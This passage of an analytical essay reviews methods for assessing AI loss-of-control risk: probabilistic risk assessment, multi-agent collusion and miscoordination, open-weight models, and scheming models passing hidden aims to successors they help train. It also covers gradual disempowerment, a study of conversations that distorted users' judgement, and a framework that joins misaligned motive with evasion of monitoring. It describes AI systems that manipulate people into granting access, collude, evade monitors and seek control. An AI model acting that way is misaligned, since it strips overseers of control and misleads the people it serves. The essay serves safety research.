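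*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list of known failures with a taxonomy. Assessors work through the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could harm. For each item, they ask what could go wrong if the system were very good at it and if it were bad at it. They then write a scenario and trace the steps between the system and the harm in both directions.

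The assessors rate the scenario's severity from 1 to 6 and its likelihood from 0 to 8. The likelihood bands are wide, so assessors don't have to claim to know an exact figure. A table converts the two ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, the tool uses the highest estimate.

For a simple case of misuse, the likelihood is a product of three probabilities:

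*P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)*

Suppose tests find no sign that the coding agent can break into other companies' servers. The assessors put the chance that it can at one in 1,000, the chance of misuse at 2 per cent, and the chance that misuse does serious harm at 10 per cent. Multiplying these gives a two in a million chance of serious harm. If the agent does have the ability, the chance is two in 1,000, a thousand times higher. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the assessors' confidence in the capability tests, which set only a lower bound on what the agent can do.

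Abilities that are harmless alone can also be dangerous in combination. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system. A taxonomy with 30 items has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so under their method assessors examine pairs systematically and look for larger combinations in known or imagined threats.

At the time of the paper, the tool was an early version of a spreadsheet in initial user testing. Experts from high-risk industries had reviewed it and liked how it breaks scenarios into steps and records uncertainty. Wisakanto and colleagues say that their method, like all current ones, cannot completely address unknown unknowns, and they advise leaving an ample margin for them. The advice is sensible, but the right size for the margin depends on risks the assessors don't know about.

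Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends managing factors outside the model: where people use it, what tools and access it has, and what it is allowed to do with them. This largely avoids the question of what the model can do. If the software company's agent contacts outside servers only to install software, the company could keep its own copies of that software and remove the agent's connection to those servers. The agent could then reach far fewer servers, even if it had an undiscovered ability to break into them.

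This seems the best available answer, and the company can begin before anyone has established what the model can do. But Apollo Research expects commercial and strategic pressure to widen access over time, and warns that an advanced system might manipulate people into granting more. The company would have to treat each request for wider access as a new hazard, including those from its own engineers.

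### Many agents at once

A group of agents can cause harm that none of them would cause alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they have compatible aims but get in one another's way, and collude when they cooperate in ways that people don't want. The paper also names seven risk factors, including network effects, selection pressures and information that some agents have and others lack.

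Agents can miscoordinate without bad intentions. Suppose the software company's agent sends a supplier a bug report whenever a test fails, and the supplier's agent answers every report with a new release. If each release breaks another test, the two agents could exchange hundreds of reports and releases overnight. Both would be following their instructions, and each company's monitor would record routine work.

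Researchers had identified collusion as a hazard more than a year before OpenAI's agents shared a message board in July 2026, but identifying a hazard does little good unless someone builds an adequate barrier against it.

Testing every combination of agents is impractical. A group of 1,200 agents contains 719,400 pairs, so testing each pair for one minute would take about 500 days and would still miss any behaviour that needs three or more agents.

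Existing methods have done little to address failures that several AI systems share. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* leaves them to later work. Wisakanto and colleagues say that current approaches often focus on one system at a time, and they call for ways to model shared failures.

Bayesian networks can represent failures that share a cause, but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, a standard network can't directly represent a feedback loop because its arrows can't form a cycle. For example, it can't directly show bug reports leading to releases that cause more bug reports. Analysts can get around this by repeating the network for each time step, so that Monday's release affects Tuesday's report, but the model quickly becomes very large.

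A barrier can work even if nobody has predicted how the agents will interact. American stock exchanges normally halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, whichever trading programs caused the fall. The software company could similarly cap the number of reports its agents send in an hour and give one person a switch that stops them all. OpenAI has tested part of this kind of protection by having agents look for hidden channels between supposedly isolated machines.

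The exchanges can halt trading because the trades pass through them. Agents from different companies interact on the open internet, where nobody has a comparable way to stop them. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make "multi-agent stability" one of ten principles for managing AI agents, in a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They also say that practices for multi-agent systems are still being researched and are less established than those for some of the other principles.

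### Harm outside the developer's boundary

Carlucci and colleagues limited their analysis to the AI company. They recorded the theft of a model as a loss of the company's intellectual property. They treated any harm the thief then causes with the model as a loss to society, which belongs to a separate, higher level. They worried that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too vague to produce usable requirements.

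That choice is reasonable for one paper, but if every developer makes it, no one analyses the most serious harms. The Ministry of Defence can tell a project to pass a hazard to the project it belongs to, whereas a developer whose model could disrupt hospitals would have to notify thousands of them.

Open-weight models have hardly any boundary, because their developers publish the files needed to run them. Anyone can download a model and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and no company can switch off every copy. Bengio and colleagues report estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones, so an ability that a company contains today may be public within a year. Hospitals, banks and power companies therefore have roughly that long to strengthen their defences.

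Apollo Research offers a vocabulary for how bad the harm outside could get. It reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios and compared them by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it would be to stop the harm once it had begun. It then defined three degrees of loss of control:

- Deviation causes some harm, but stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use for events of national importance.
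- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

The July break-in at Hugging Face would presumably count as a deviation. The scale is approximate, but including persistence is useful because it draws attention to the people outside the developer who would have to find and remove whatever escaped.

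Researchers have got furthest with numbers in the case of cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Murray and colleagues, which an associated study applied to attackers who use AI. In simplified form, the calculation is:

*yearly harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per attack*

The researchers start from historical data on attacks without AI. They then ask experts how much a model's results on standard cybersecurity tests should change each quantity. In some experiments, language models take the experts' place. If AI raised all four quantities by half, yearly harm would rise by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about five. The researchers found that AI increases the risk across the types of attack they modelled, in some cases by making attackers more capable and in others by letting them attack more often or letting less skilled people take part.

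These estimates depend heavily on the experts' judgment, since a test score doesn't determine how many more attacks will succeed. The historical baseline will also become less useful as attackers adopt AI in ways that investigators can't see, because few attacks will be known to have happened without it. The method also relies on a catalogue of known attack steps, and no such catalogue exists for loss of control.

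Bengio and colleagues have responded to the gaps in prevention by making societal resilience a fourth main area of research, alongside assessing risks, developing safe systems and controlling them after release. Their examples include patching critical software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Such barriers work no matter which developer's model is used in an attack, but developers don't have to pay for them, so somebody else has to be persuaded or required to build them.

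### Successors built largely by AI

AI companies increasingly use AI to develop AI. According to Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026), company leaders have talked publicly about automating individual researchers by 2028, and possibly the entire research process.

Apollo Research is mainly concerned that a model with unintended aims could pass them on to the next model. A research agent might choose the next model's training examples, write the code that rewards good answers and grade the results. Each of these tasks would let it influence that model.

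A simple calculation shows why inheritance matters. Suppose each new model has a 5 per cent chance of acquiring a hidden flaw and passes any flaw it has to its successor. After ten generations, the chance that the current model is flawed is

*1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent*

and it continues to rise. If an independent inspection removes half of the inherited flaws in each generation, the chance levels off at just under 10 per cent. But if the old model carries out the inspection, it may miss exactly the flaws that it passed on, and the figure climbs as though nobody had inspected anything.

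Automation may also remove people who would have raised the alarm. If a project goes from 50 researchers to three researchers and 1,000 agents, only three people are left who might notice something odd and complain.

Apollo Research used published threat scenarios and its own expertise to map routes by which a highly capable, scheming model could cause loss of control without human help in carrying out the steps. The map doesn't cover honest mistakes, such as a misleading test that one model writes and the next three models inherit. Apollo Research plans to work out the mechanisms, outcomes and mitigations in more detail.

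STPA's table of AI-specific causes also leaves out self-improving systems. The closest result comes from Carlucci and colleagues' FRAM analysis, in which an agent's code gradually becomes the standard for judging its later code.

A developer whose model helps to train its successor could keep the final tests and the training records where the old model can't alter them, and have people and another company's model examine the new one. Nobody has measured how many inherited flaws this would catch. A developer could plant known flaws in a small model, let it help to train a successor, and see how many the inspectors find. This would give a first estimate, but only for flaws that people know how to plant.

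### Gradual loss of human influence

All the hazards so far involve something going wrong with an AI system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system seized power or made a sudden leap in ability.

The argument starts with why economies and governments serve people reasonably well today. People influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Less obviously, both also need people to run them. About 60 per cent of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. A company has to attract workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers who are healthy and educated enough to earn money.

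If AI does most work better and more cheaply than people, companies and states depend less on people. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Companies that gain from automation can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder to slow the process through politics.

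People might not notice their disempowerment for a long time. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI systems outbid them.

The software company's hazard log would not include this risk. Replacing another engineer with an agent might pass every review, and the company might be right that the product had become safer. The harm would come from millions of similar decisions across the economy, and no single company could prevent it by deciding differently.

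*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in this and similar scenarios, and observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is a weak point, because if progress stalled while people were still needed for a third of all work, they would keep much of their bargaining power. Norway is another reason for doubt. Its state gets a large part of its income from oil and remains a democracy, so a government can stay responsive without relying entirely on workers' taxes. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, police and courts, while the state Kulveit and colleagues describe might not need its citizens for that work.

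Safety methods have barely addressed the loss of human influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies failure-mode analysis to it and distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1, from how likely they are to lose it permanently. The distinction is helpful because people routinely delegate decisions and can usually take them back. But the scale is conceptual shorthand and leaves open how influence is divided among people, so analysts can't yet use it to determine whether human influence fell from one year to the next.

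Apollo Research's three degrees have no clear place for this outcome either. If people permanently lose influence but stay alive and comfortable, the loss is too lasting to count as bounded, and it isn't extinction.

The best measurements so far concern individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a conversation could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In some other cases, people sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

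Among conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe cases of weakened judgement became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. Users also rated the conversations containing these cases more favourably than average. If people like exchanges that weaken their judgement, a company that trains its models on user ratings may make the problem worse, and complaints won't provide an early warning.

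For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could study only single conversations. They describe the disempowerment in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario as more permanent and widespread than the kind they studied. Two of the study's four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They suggest that teams of people and AI may outcompete people alone before AI replaces people altogether. If the people in those teams mostly accept what the AI proposes, important work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it.

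Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists the measures they propose: estimating how far disempowerment has gone, preventing excessive AI influence and strengthening human influence. These are aims more than barriers, because a barrier would need a threshold, such as a limit on how many of a court's decisions AI may draft, and someone with the authority to enforce it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control may go undetected until people have already given up their authority. It suggests that forecasting from long-term data might reveal the trend sooner.

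### The case that these are control problems

Advocates of system safety can fairly object that STPA could handle most of these categories. It can cover losses as large as economic collapse or human extinction, and its control structure can extend beyond a single company. An analyst could put voters, courts and regulators at the top, AI companies in the middle and thousands of agents at the bottom. Gradual disempowerment would then appear as public feedback that no longer changes what companies and governments do.

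This is a clear way to describe the problem, and it would lead analysts to ask useful questions about who can still reverse which decisions. It remains a proposal, however. Defenders of probabilistic methods are in a similar position:

| Approach | Demonstrated | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | It finds late commands and missing feedback that tests of a model alone would not reveal, in studies of invented or composite organisations | Use on many agents, self-improving AI, systems with no single controller, and AI far more capable than people |
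| PRA for AI | Assessors have a structured procedure and a tool that outside experts have reviewed | Dependable estimates of catastrophic risk |
| Scenario-based risk models | Researchers can estimate how AI changes the risk from several kinds of cyberattack | Comparable estimates for loss of control |

Regulation has developed faster than the methods. Jackson and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and that experts don't agree on what it means. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists as unsolved how to make risk models comprehensive enough and how to capture dependencies between risks.

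*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tries to combine warning signs that earlier work mostly measured one at a time. It divides loss of control into a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and the evasion of monitoring, and splits these into 13 aspects, each with a test. The paper concludes that developers could use the framework to predict and reduce the risk before it materialises. Considering all three together is an improvement, since a model with only one of them is much less dangerous. But the tests measure behaviour, so a reassuring result is least reliable for a model that is good at evading monitoring, and the fourth condition remains unmet.

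Extending STPA to a whole society is also difficult because nobody has the authority to assign a missing command among competing companies and governments. At the software company, analysts can ask the head of engineering to do this. The AI systems at the bottom of the diagram could also influence every controller above them by drafting laws, advising ministers or persuading voters, so analysts could not assume that the controllers' judgement was independent of the systems they control.

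A smaller system would be a better place to start. Analysts could take one institution, such as a tax office, and record each year which decisions AI makes, how often officials overrule it, and whether the staff could do the work without it. Officials could test the last point by switching the AI off for a week.
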